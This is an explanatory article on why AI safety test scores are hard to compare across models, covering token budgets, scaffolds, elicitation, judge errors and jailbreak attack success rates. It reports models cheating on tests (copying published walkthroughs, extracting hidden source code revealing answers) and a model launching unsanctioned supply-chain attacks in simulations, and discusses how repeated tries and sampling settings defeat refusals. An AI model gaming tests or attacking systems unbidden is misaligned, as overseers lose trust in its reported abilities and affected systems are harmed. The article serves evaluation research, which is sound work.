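# Why AI safety test results are hard to compare between models

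## What is an AI safety test, and when are two results comparable?

An AI safety test, or safety evaluation, is a procedure that gives an AI model tasks or situations and scores what it does, to learn about the risk the model poses. Developers run such tests before they release a model and publish results in a document called a system card. Government bodies run them too, including the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the British government, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the United States. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced draft guidance for testers, said that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation were only beginning to emerge.

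Most safety tests produce a score. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, an online essay, describes how most readers compare a new score with the last one they saw and never look at the methodology. Whether that comparison means anything depends on how the testers produced the two scores. Testers often adjust a test to the model they are testing, so two scores from tests with the same name can measure different things.

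### The parts of a test

A fairly simple test of hacking ability shows the parts of a safety test. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a standard exercise in computer security, someone hides a short string of text (the flag) in a vulnerable computer system, and the player has to break in and retrieve it. AISI has a collection of these challenges at several levels of difficulty, and in April 2026 it tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview on them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

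The challenges are the tasks in a test, and their format determines much of what the score can mean. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) points out that naming the capital of Laos from memory is different from picking it out of a list with London, Paris and Rome.

The set-up is everything in the run apart from the model and the tasks. It includes the prompt, the written instructions that tell the model what to attack and what to hand in. A language model by itself only produces text, so the testers also need a scaffold (many sources call it a harness). This software runs the model in a loop, passes its commands to a computer, returns the output and keeps some memory of earlier steps. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), a scaffold that preserves the state of the work and retries failed actions may let a model finish a long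 task that it never completes with a simpler scaffold.

Results can also depend on settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, and the reasoning effort, which controls how long the model works on a problem before it answers. *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns that the same model may have materially different capabilities depending on which company's servers run it.

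AISI also caps the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) a model may read and write on each attempt. This cap, called the token budget, was 50 million tokens on the practitioner and expert challenges and 2.5 million on the easier ones. The size of the budget affects results. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that models solved about 8% of the tasks in its suite only once the budget reached 10 million tokens or more.

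The set-up also includes safeguards, the refusal training and filters that stop a public model from helping with an attack. A refusal can look like inability in the results, so a tester who wants to measure ability may switch the safeguards off. AISI did so for *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a study of OpenAI models, and cautions that the results do not reflect performance in public deployment.

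A judge, either a person or a program, must then decide whether an attempt succeeded. For a capture-the-flag challenge, the judge can be a few lines of code that compare the submitted string with the hidden one, which is a large part of the format's appeal. Many other safety tests score free text, and the judge is often a second language model.

The last part of a test is aggregation, the rule that turns many attempts into one score. AISI averaged five runs on the expert challenges. If a model solves a challenge in 30% of attempts, averaging gives it an expected score of 0.30 on that challenge. A rule that awards the point for at least one success in five attempts gives the same model an expected score of 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83. Aggregation can also discard information. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks (standard sets of test items) in *How should AI Safety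 Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail rates, which count a minor failure the same as a serious one.

The protocol is the written procedure that specifies all of this. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government department ISED, asks evaluators to state their protocol, what they meant to measure, and why the protocol is suitable for measuring it.

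### Capability, safeguard and propensity tests

Capture-the-flag is a capability test, which measures what a model can do. A safeguard test measures how well a model and its filters refuse harmful requests, including those from people who try to trick them. A propensity test measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has capability, safeguard and propensity results. SecurityWeek reported a perfect score on ExploitBench, a capability test that measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. It also reported OpenAI's safeguard result, in which the model declined 91.5% of cyber-related jailbreak attempts (attempts to talk or trick a model past its refusals), against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI tested propensity in simulations, where GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software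 that other people's systems depend on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

So we need to say which risk we mean when we call a model "safer". On those figures, GPT-6 Astra is harder to misuse than its predecessor but, in one kind of situation, more likely to do damage without being asked. A high capability score may itself indicate that a model is less safe. Yu and colleagues point out that GPT-5 outperforms the much older GPT-2 but may still rank below it on safety, because GPT-2 isn't capable of helping someone design a weapon.

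All these scores are also proxies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that nobody carries out a biological attack to test the risk of one. Testers measure something intermediate, such as whether a model can supply accurate laboratory information, and infer the risk from that.

### What makes two scores comparable

Two scores support the claim that one model is safer or more capable than another only if they estimate the same quantity and each measures it validly. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Comparison requires valid measurement* about attack success rates, the share of harmful goals for which an attack works. They expect it to hold for other tests too.

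A score's estimand, a term from statistics, is the quantity the score is meant to estimate. For AISI's 73%, the estimand is roughly the chance that Mythos Preview solves an expert challenge on a single attempt, averaged over the challenges, in AISI's set-up and with up to 50 million tokens. A different token budget or aggregation rule would change the estimand, even if the label stayed the same.

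Their analogy is a medical trial in which 40% of patients on the standard treatment are alive after three years, and 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after two. These figures don't show that the new treatment is better, however many patients took part, because some of the patients alive at two years may die before the third. A confidence interval would not help, since it only describes the chance variation around each figure.

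Test results depend on the token budget, much as medical study results depend on follow-up time. AISI estimated that one recent model, given 2.5 million tokens per task, could complete with 80% reliability cyber tasks that take a human around 40 minutes. With 50 million tokens per task, the estimate rose to around 4 hours. A tester who gave an older model the large budget and a newer one the small budget could easily rank them in the wrong order.

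Some differences in procedure don't change the estimand. On its easier challenges, AISI averaged results over ten runs for models up to Claude 4 Opus and over five runs from GPT-5 onwards. Because the score is an average, using fewer runs only makes the estimate noisier. If AISI had counted a challenge as solved after at least one success, cutting the runs from ten to five would have changed the estimand.

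Tests can measure the same quantity with different set-ups. To learn how models respond to a particular prompt, testers must use that prompt for every model. But if they want to know how much a skilled attacker could get out of each model, they may need different prompts, because a prompt that suits one model but confuses another measures this only for the first. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that scoring should always be the same for every model, but that how uniform prompts and settings should be depends on what the testers want to learn.

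A shared estimand does little to make two results comparable if the test fails to measure it. Capture-the-flag tests are known to fail when models look up the answers. NIST reviewed transcripts of models working on Cybench, a public set of challenges from past competitions, and found that some had looked up published walkthroughs online and sometimes copied out the flag. An automatic judge counts these as successes because the flag is correct. NIST caught only OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 solving challenges this way. GPT-5 did so more often than the older o3, so the error distorted the comparison between them as well as their scores. Removing invalid successes can change a result substantially. OpenAI reports that METR, an independent evaluator, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person roughly 13 hours, then lowered the estimate to about 6 hours after human reviewers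 removed successes that the model had achieved by exploiting shortcuts.

Judges that interpret text also make uneven errors. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), the same open-ended answers from GPT-5.5 ranked second-best for safety under GPT-5.5's own judge and close to worst under judges from other providers.

Two results can be exactly comparable and still have no bearing on safety. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a test that counts a response as unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus". Problems with comparison also arise outside laboratories. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, 2026) argues that crash and disengagement reports from automated cars are good evidence for monitoring but poor evidence for ranking, because fleets differ in where they drive, how much they drive and which events are recorded.

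### Reproducibility

A result is reproducible if the same test gives the same result again. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) scores this separately from comparability. It assesses comparability by checking whether scores from different set-ups or organisations diverge, and reproducibility by checking whether a report gives the basic settings an outsider needs to rerun the test. Of some 50,000 published combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of those settings, usually the limit on output length or the temperature.

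Either property can exist without the other. AISI could rerun a test at 2.5 million tokens and again at 50 million, get steady figures every time, and still have no business comparing one model's low-budget score with another's high-budget score. The opposite case is a public attack contest. NIST describes one in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. Nobody can reassemble that crowd with the same skills and the same ideas. But the 13 models faced it together, and if the attackers spread their effort fairly evenly, the success rates still bear on which models held up better. (The aggregation rule matters here too. At least one attack succeeded against every model, so under an "any success" rule all 13 tie.)

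Official requirements have so far tended to focus on reproducibility. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers' evaluations to show internal validity, external validity (whether results hold outside the test) and reproducibility, but it does not list comparability with other developers' results.

### Ranking, tracking and thresholds

How much comparability anyone needs depends on what they want the result for.

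Ranking models from different developers has the strictest requirements. The tests have to estimate the same quantity for every model, and errors have to affect all the models about equally. A single institute using a single set of tasks comes closest to meeting these conditions. AISI, for example, has used its own tests to estimate how many months open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the leading ones. Even then, small gaps may not reflect real differences. Digital Today reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's hardest challenges and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%. Earlier the same month, AISI had put Mythos Preview at 73% on expert challenges. The difference between Mythos Preview's two scores is larger than the gap between the two models, and a change in the tasks, a change in the model or run-to-run variation could each explain it.

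Tracking one developer's models over time is less demanding. The protocol can be unique to that developer as long as it stays the same, and an error that inflates every score by the same amount doesn't change the trend. When the protocol has to change, testers can rerun the older models, as METR did after it enlarged its task set and moved to new testing software. Even a fixed protocol can affect the measured trend, because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. AISI's estimate of the past year's progress in cyber ability was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens per task than at 2.5 million. Results can also differ between versions of a model that share a name. After its first report on Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the model under the same name. That version completed both of AISI's simulated networks, including one that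 the earlier version had not completed.

Deciding whether a model crosses a danger threshold doesn't require another model's score. OpenAI, for example, defines its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in words. One way for a model to reach it is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems, without human help. How well a test measures this depends on whether its simulated systems fairly represent real ones and whether the testers gave the model a proper chance to succeed.

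In such a decision, a success is stronger evidence than a failure. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model broke through Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, in all 12 runs. The model can therefore do at least this much with its safeguards off. A failure may only mean that the token budget was too small. No model that AISI tested could complete The Last Ones, an earlier simulated network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, until the budget reached at least 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have placed all of them below the threshold.

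Test results need to be comparable if a regulator applies one threshold to several developers. The threshold in effect ranks a model just under it as safer than a model just over it, so the developer with the weaker test looks safer.

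## Why are tests of dangerous abilities adjusted to each model?

When a model fails a hacking task, the tester learns only that it failed in one particular set-up. The model scores zero if it lacks the skill, but it also scores zero if it misreads the instructions, submits the right answer in the wrong format, loses track of what it did an hour earlier, runs out of tokens or refuses to take part.

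Testers adjust the set-up to rule out these other explanations. This is usually called elicitation, and it involves changing the prompt, the tools or other parts of the set-up so that a model shows an ability it has but doesn't display by default. With dangerous abilities, the main worry is underestimation, because people who want to misuse a model can experiment too, and some may do so for longer than the testers did.

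Testers adjust the set-up for each model because no single set-up brings out the best in all of them. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes elicitation as partly a craft, with methods that are often inconsistent and transfer poorly across models and tasks. A prompt developed for last year's model may work poorly on this year's, so testers have to start again. They also can't be sure when they have finished, because a better set-up may exist that nobody has tried.

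AISI also cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as multiplying the training compute (the computing used to build the model) by 5 to 20. The numbers match a December 2023 review by Davidson and colleagues, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. The review took published gains from techniques such as tool use and better prompting, without running new experiments, and estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same gains. For most techniques, the estimate was more than 5 times the training compute, and for some it was more than 20 times. The review is now three years old, and developers have since built some of these techniques into the models themselves, so the estimates are a poor guide to how much elicitation adds today.

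### What testers change, and how much it matters

The wording of the prompt is the easiest thing to change. Testers clear up ambiguous instructions, ask for answers in a format the model handles well, or tell the model to break the task into steps. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured how much wording matters on everyday tasks. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 165 general-assistant tasks, such as finding information online, and 26 simulated customer-service tasks. For each task they had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of the instructions, then divided each model's accuracy on the paraphrases by its accuracy on the original wording.

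Most models coped well when the researchers made tools fail or changed the format of the data, but sensitivity to paraphrasing varied substantially from model to model. That variation is a bigger problem for comparisons than a general drop in scores would be. In elicitation, testers look for prompts that make a model do better, but Rabanser and colleagues capped the ratio at 1, so a model that did better after the rewording got no credit. The study therefore probably understates what a determined tester could find.

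Tools make a more obvious difference. Without a command line, a model can describe an attack but can't carry one out. Some of the best-documented examples of what tools and scaffolds do come not from safety testing but from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based computer games whose rules the player has to work out. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the games, describes a run in which the model could execute its own code. GPT-6 Astra wrote programs to read the game board, search for moves and plan ahead, and in one maze game it added a new program for each kind of enemy it met. ARC Prize treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and keeps it separate from its comparison with human players, who had no such help. For a test of misuse, the combined performance is usually the right thing to measure, because attackers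 can give a model tools too.

ARC-AGI-3 also produced the clearest recent evidence about scaffolds. In July 2026 OpenAI looked into why its model GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly on the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the problem to memory. The official scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of play passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also deleted the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of deleting old moves, used compaction, which replaces earlier material with a summary. On the same public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

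OpenAI had an interest in that outcome, but ARC Prize then found a large effect itself when it ran GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds. Its Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. Its Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
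|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Effort changes the score by 45 points in the Standard harness but by only about three in the Provider Adapter harness, partly because scores there are already close to 100%. A tester who used only one of the two harnesses would misjudge how much effort matters. More effort doesn't always help: in the Standard harness, low effort did worse than none. So testers can't safely tune one setting at a time and add up the gains. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI plots results across levels of effort instead of giving a single score, which at least shows readers how much the results depend on that setting.

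A scaffold can affect how often a model cheats, as well as how capable it appears. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR believes the prompts in a scaffold can influence how often a model cheats. Its estimate of the length of task the model could complete ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored the cheating.

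For cyber tests, the token budget is the adjustment with the most evidence behind it. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports an experiment that AISI ran with Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. Each ran models released before and during November 2025 on a subset of its own private hacking tasks, with much larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both also gave the models a way to keep track of a long history.

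Both older and newer models gained substantially from the larger token budget, and the newer ones gained more. Success rates in AISI's tests rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled, and going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens is a little over four doublings. An average run cost only around $10. AISI cautions that it had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely, and that it can't fully separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. But the models it compared used the same type of scaffold, so the scaffold alone is unlikely to explain why the newer ones gained more.

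Other results also show models doing better with larger token budgets. The Decoder reported that Lyptus Research put GPT-5.3 Codex's cyber time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that a model can handle) at 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. For frontier models in mid-2026, AISI estimated roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours at 50 million. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on two simulated networks and found that performance rose with the logarithm of the token budget, with no sign of a plateau.

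These gains are large because the tokens a model needs grow with the length of the task. AISI estimates that a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work, and billions for a week's. A token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these tend to be most like a real attack. Extra tokens help much less where the model can't check its own work. On a set of medical conversations, every model AISI tested stopped improving within the usual token budget.

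Testers can also let a model try more than once. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) studied this at AISI with an unusually well-controlled design in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran three successive models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI on five sets of tasks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Every model had the same scaffold and the same budget for each set of tasks. Each model made five separate runs at each task and could submit up to 999 answers per run. In one version, the model was told after each submission whether the answer was correct, and in the other it was told only that the answer had been saved.

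Allowing repeated submissions raised scores on all five sets. Knowing whether an answer was correct helped most on difficult exam questions and on repairs to real software. Whether a test is more realistic with or without this feedback depends on the danger being tested. A hacker usually finds out at once whether an attack has worked, but someone following a model's laboratory instructions may not find out for weeks.

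Extra attempts can also change which model looks better, because some models are more consistent than others. Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency in all 15 models they tested, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Suppose one model solves the same half of the tasks every time, and another can solve 80% of the tasks, but with only a 50% chance of success on each attempt. With one attempt per task, the consistent model scores 50% and the other averages 40%. If a task counts as solved after one success in five attempts, the less consistent model averages 77.5%, while the consistent one still scores 50%.

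Refusals need a different kind of adjustment. Besides switching off the filters around a model, testers can ask the developer for a helpful-only version, which hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. METR received a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that it calls "railfree" alongside the final one. Only the developer of a closed model can supply such a version, so outside testers depend on developers for it. If one company supplies it and another doesn't, the second company's model looks less dangerous because its refusals count as inability.

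Finally, if more than one company offers the model, testers have to choose whose servers to use. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that providers may allow different lengths of text, or may compress the model by storing its numbers less precisely. Configuration mistakes can also make a model perform worse without this being obvious from the scores, and the risk is greatest when testers host the model themselves. The Network advises testers to try a few tasks first, compare the results with the developer's published ones and investigate any large gap. This is closer to checking equipment than to bringing out hidden ability, but it can affect a comparison in the same way.

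### When the order of the models changes

A change of set-up can alter a ranking only if it affects some models' scores more than others. The evidence shows that larger token budgets do this, but mostly without changing the order. Newer models usually score higher at large budgets, so more tokens tend to widen a lead that the newer model already has. But AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the set. A tester who happened to choose many of those tasks could get the opposite ranking.

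The best-known apparent reversal comes from ARC-AGI-3. On the official leaderboard, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI then compared its own 38.3% result for Sol with Opus 5's 30.2%. But the 38.3% comes from the public games, where Sol had also scored higher in the official scaffold, at 13.3% instead of 7.8%. A fair comparison would need Opus 5's score on the same games, with the settings that suit it best. The episode does show that a good part of Sol's deficit came from the scaffold.

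ARC Prize had chosen a plain scaffold to make the comparison fair by testing every model under the same conditions. OpenAI objected that this scaffold deletes a model's earlier reasoning, which puts its models at a particular disadvantage because they learn in training to rely on that reasoning and keep it when people use them in ChatGPT. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted general settings that any customer can use but ruled out scaffolds built for the benchmark. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

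An invented example shows how both sides can be right. Testers give models A and B the same 100 hacking tasks with the same prompt, and A solves more. They then spend a week on each model looking for a better prompt. B improves greatly when told to write a plan and check every step, but the same advice only slows A down. The numbers below show how many tasks each model solved.

| | Common prompt | Best prompt found for A | Best prompt found for B |
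|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 66 | 48 |
| Model B | 45 | 41 | 74 |

When both models get the same prompt, A scores 60 and B scores 45. These are the right scores for predicting what happens when people use that prompt without adjusting it, as an unskilled attacker who copied it from a website might. With the best prompt for each model, A scores 66 and B scores 74. These are the right scores for estimating how much a skilled person could get out of each model after a week's work, so a ranking of how dangerous the models are in expert hands should put B first.

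Two other pairs in the table are misleading. Comparing A's 66 with B's 45 is no use for either purpose, because A was tuned and B wasn't. If the testers had chosen B's best prompt as the common one, B would have come out ahead, 74 to 48. Even when both models get the same prompt, the choice of prompt can determine which one scores higher.

ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score for its games and labels them. There is a good case for doing the same for dangerous abilities because, as AISI points out, attackers vary in technical skill, knowledge of the subject and how much computing they can afford. McFadyen and colleagues similarly say that results at high budgets are informative about well-funded attackers, and results at low budgets about people with few resources.

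Holding the set-up fixed also becomes harder to justify as models improve. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* explains that AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens in its long-running series of cyber time horizons to keep results comparable. AISI found that even under that cap, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in the set, which take a person up to 12 hours. With a higher cap, success rates would have been too high for AISI to calculate a horizon. The cap kept the series consistent, but by then the results revealed very little about the limits of the newest models.

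### The Zero Energy result

The difference between models looks total on Zero Energy, the simulated network that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into in all 12 of its runs. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives GPT-6 Astra's count as 11 out of 11, with a twelfth run that ended early because of an unrelated fault.

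The models started on a Linux machine connected to the network, without any login details for it. They had to take control of the research department's Windows systems by recovering a scrambled form of the administrator's password. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, draws on AISI's technical report for the conditions of the test. The main ones were these:

- OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off.
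- The network had automatic protection on its machines, but no people or AI systems watched for the attack or responded to it.
- A mistake in a router's configuration let the models send traffic that seemed to come from inside the network. They could reach protected servers without first breaking into the outer machines.
- A Windows feature that protects stored login details was off, because it worked badly inside the simulation.
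- The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users.

Most of these conditions made the attack easier than it would be against a well-run company, although a small network also offers fewer ways in. The conditions limit what the result implies about real companies, but if they were the same for all three models, they can't explain why two succeeded and the third failed.

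All three models seem to have had the same access. AISI's statement about disabled safeguards covers all three, and Thesis9 describes the extra access as something they had in common. It is unconfirmed whether GPT-5.6 Sol also had the same budget. Thesis9 gives no token limit, time limit or number of attempts for Sol, and repeats AISI's caution that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

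The missing budget matters because the successful runs were long. According to Zorz, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens and took 15.4 hours. The cap of 50 million tokens that AISI used for its expert challenges would have turned at least half of those successes into failures. A time limit could also have made two models with perfect records look quite different. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, so a one-day limit would have stopped more than half of its successful runs but at most half of GPT-6.2 Astra's.

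The result is therefore strong evidence about the two Astra models, and AISI calls even their success "a floor, not a ceiling". It is much weaker evidence about Sol, because we don't know how close Sol came to succeeding or whether a larger budget would have been enough.

Tests by Irregular suggest a smaller gap. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on a set of simulated network attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94%. The scores were 100% and 85% on finding and exploiting software flaws, and 52% and 51% on evading detection. The two sets of results are compatible, because tasks that both models nearly always solve can't show a difference in ability, while a single very hard task can make a moderate difference look like one between complete success and complete failure. Irregular also concluded that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets, which seems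 to conflict with AISI's description of Zero Energy as a hardened network. However, the two organisations attacked different systems, and Zero Energy had no defenders and an accidental way past its outer machines.

### When the testers try harder with one model

Elicitation can also create the kind of error it is supposed to prevent if testers put more work into one model than another. For example, two equally capable models might have scores that vary by prompt, following the same bell curve with a standard deviation of five points. The testers try 20 prompts on the new model and two on the old one, and report the best score for each. On average, the best of 20 draws from a bell curve is about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of two is about 0.56 above. The new model therefore scores about six and a half points higher, only because the testers tried more prompts on it.

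The problem with the comparison depends on why scores vary between prompts. If they vary by chance, the best score is partly luck, and testers can correct for this by choosing the prompt on one set of tasks and reporting results on another. If some prompts really are better, the new model's score is genuine, but the old model's score is too low because nobody looked for its best prompt, and using a separate set of tasks doesn't fix that.

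Published tests contain many small inequalities of this sort. In its first report on Claude Mythos Preview, AISI compared models on a simulated network but varied the number of runs and the token limits. Several recent models had some runs of up to 100 million tokens, while the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o had none above 10 million. This probably made little difference, because models of that age tended to stop improving early, but the comparison can't confirm it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports the success rate of whichever scaffold performed best. This is a sensible way to estimate what an attacker could achieve, but it gives a model tested in more scaffolds more chances at a high score.

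Developers can unintentionally skew a comparison by helping assessors test their models. OpenAI, for example, gave METR a guide for outside assessors on setting up Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. Because developers know their own models best, such help makes the result for OpenAI's model more accurate. If other developers offer less help, it also makes OpenAI's model look more capable, and so more dangerous, by comparison. A developer that wanted a reassuring result would therefore have a reason to withhold help.

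Giving every model an identical set-up doesn't fully solve the problem, as the argument over ARC-AGI-3 showed. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models at matched budgets across a wide range, but they acknowledge that a shared framework may still fail to bring out everything a model can do. The hours that skilled people spend on prompts and scaffolds are also harder to equalise than tokens, which are easy to count. An hour of a developer's time may be worth several of an outsider's.

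Part of the uncertainty about Zero Energy would be fairly cheap to remove, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost $168. AISI could give GPT-5.6 Sol a budget at least as large as the longest successful Astra run and publish how far it got at each stage. If Sol were still making progress when the tokens ran out, its failures would be better evidence of too small a budget than of limited ability. If it had stopped making progress long before then, the budget would be an unlikely explanation, and the remaining doubt would be about prompts and scaffolds.

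## When does a lower attack success rate mean a safer model?

Safeguard testers leave a model's safeguards on and try to get past them. They usually report an attack success rate, but a model with a lower rate isn't necessarily safer.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when a developer calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests someone built. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that attack success rates often can't support such a claim, because of how testers count attempts, judge responses and choose requests.

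Testers normally calculate the attack success rate per goal, meaning a harmful request such as asking for help with a phishing website. They may make hundreds of attempts at one goal, but it still counts only once.

### The number of tries

Suppose each attempt at a goal has the same chance of success, p, and the attempts are independent. The chance that all K attempts fail is (1 − p)ᴷ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. If p = 0.01, this chance is 1% for a single attempt and about 98% for 392 attempts (1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98), although the model hasn't changed.

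The number 392 comes from a published comparison in which Huang and colleagues tested two kinds of attack on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. Their own method, which varies the model's text generation settings, scored 0.89. An established method, which automatically searches for wording that defeats refusals, scored 0.31. They concluded that their method was more effective.

Chouldechova and colleagues found from the experiment's description that the two scores measure different things. The new method produced eight responses at each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. The older method ran its search for 500 steps and then produced one response. So 0.89 is roughly how often at least one of 392 responses succeeds, and 0.31 is how often a single response does. It would have been fairer to give the older method 392 tries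 too, using the intermediate results of its search.

They then ran their own experiment on two Llama 2 models with 100 harmful requests, collecting 49 responses to each request at each of the 49 settings. The chance that a single response succeeded stayed at about 0.2 for nearly all settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 rose as the settings made the output more random. Randomness made success less likely for many requests, but it gave others that had practically no chance a small one, which is enough when the attacker has many tries.

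Attackers may not even need a jailbreak. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods with a baseline of plain requests. They sent each plain request once, but counted a jailbreak as achieving a goal if any of about 50 tries worked. For Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in their study, the baseline's success rate was 0.31 and the best jailbreak's was 0.88. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests 50 times each, at a high temperature, and reached 0.83. They used a different judge, so 0.83 and 0.88 aren't strictly comparable, but most of the other jailbreaks scored below 0.6. A good part of the jailbreaks' apparent advantage probably came from repeated tries.

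Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found the same thing at an ordinary temperature in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B. None succeeded when sent once, but half succeeded when each was sent 100 times, according to a judge that reads the content of the response. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model will keep refusing.

The same study shows that the number and arrangement of tries can reverse a ranking of attacks. Against Vicuna 7B, another open-weight model, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request was 32 percentage points ahead of one based on fictional scenarios. After Nguyen and colleagues limited both attacks to five responses per request, the rewriting attack was 50 points behind. They had also changed how the rewriting attack searched, so the limit may not explain the whole difference.

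As in capability tests, extra tries can reverse a ranking of models. Imagine that model A always complies with 3% of harmful requests and never with the rest, while model B has a 1% chance of complying with any request on each try. With one try per request, A scores 3% and B scores 1%. With 50 tries, A still scores 3% but B scores 39%. B is safer against someone who asks once, but A is safer against someone with a script that keeps asking, unless the developer notices and closes the account. Readers can't tell from a published one-try rate which kind of model it describes.

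### Errors by the judge

In most safeguard tests the judge is a program, and it makes mistakes. Let a be the true success rate, TPR (true positive rate) the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR (false positive rate) the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. For one response per request, the rate that testers should expect to measure is

expected rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a).

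Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that a judge can be equally accurate on two equally safe models and still make one look much less safe. In their example, half of the attacks on each model truly succeed, and the judge correctly labels 80% of each model's responses.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate (a) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Real successes the judge catches (TPR) | 0.76 | 0.90 |
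| Failures the judge miscounts (FPR) | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected measured rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

For model A, the judge records 0.76 × 0.5 = 0.38 in real successes and 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.08 in false ones, for a measured attack success rate of 0.46. For model B, it records 0.45 in real successes and 0.15 in false ones, for a measured rate of 0.60. The judge misses more successes on A and raises more false alarms on B. A larger test would measure the 14-point gap more precisely but would not remove it.

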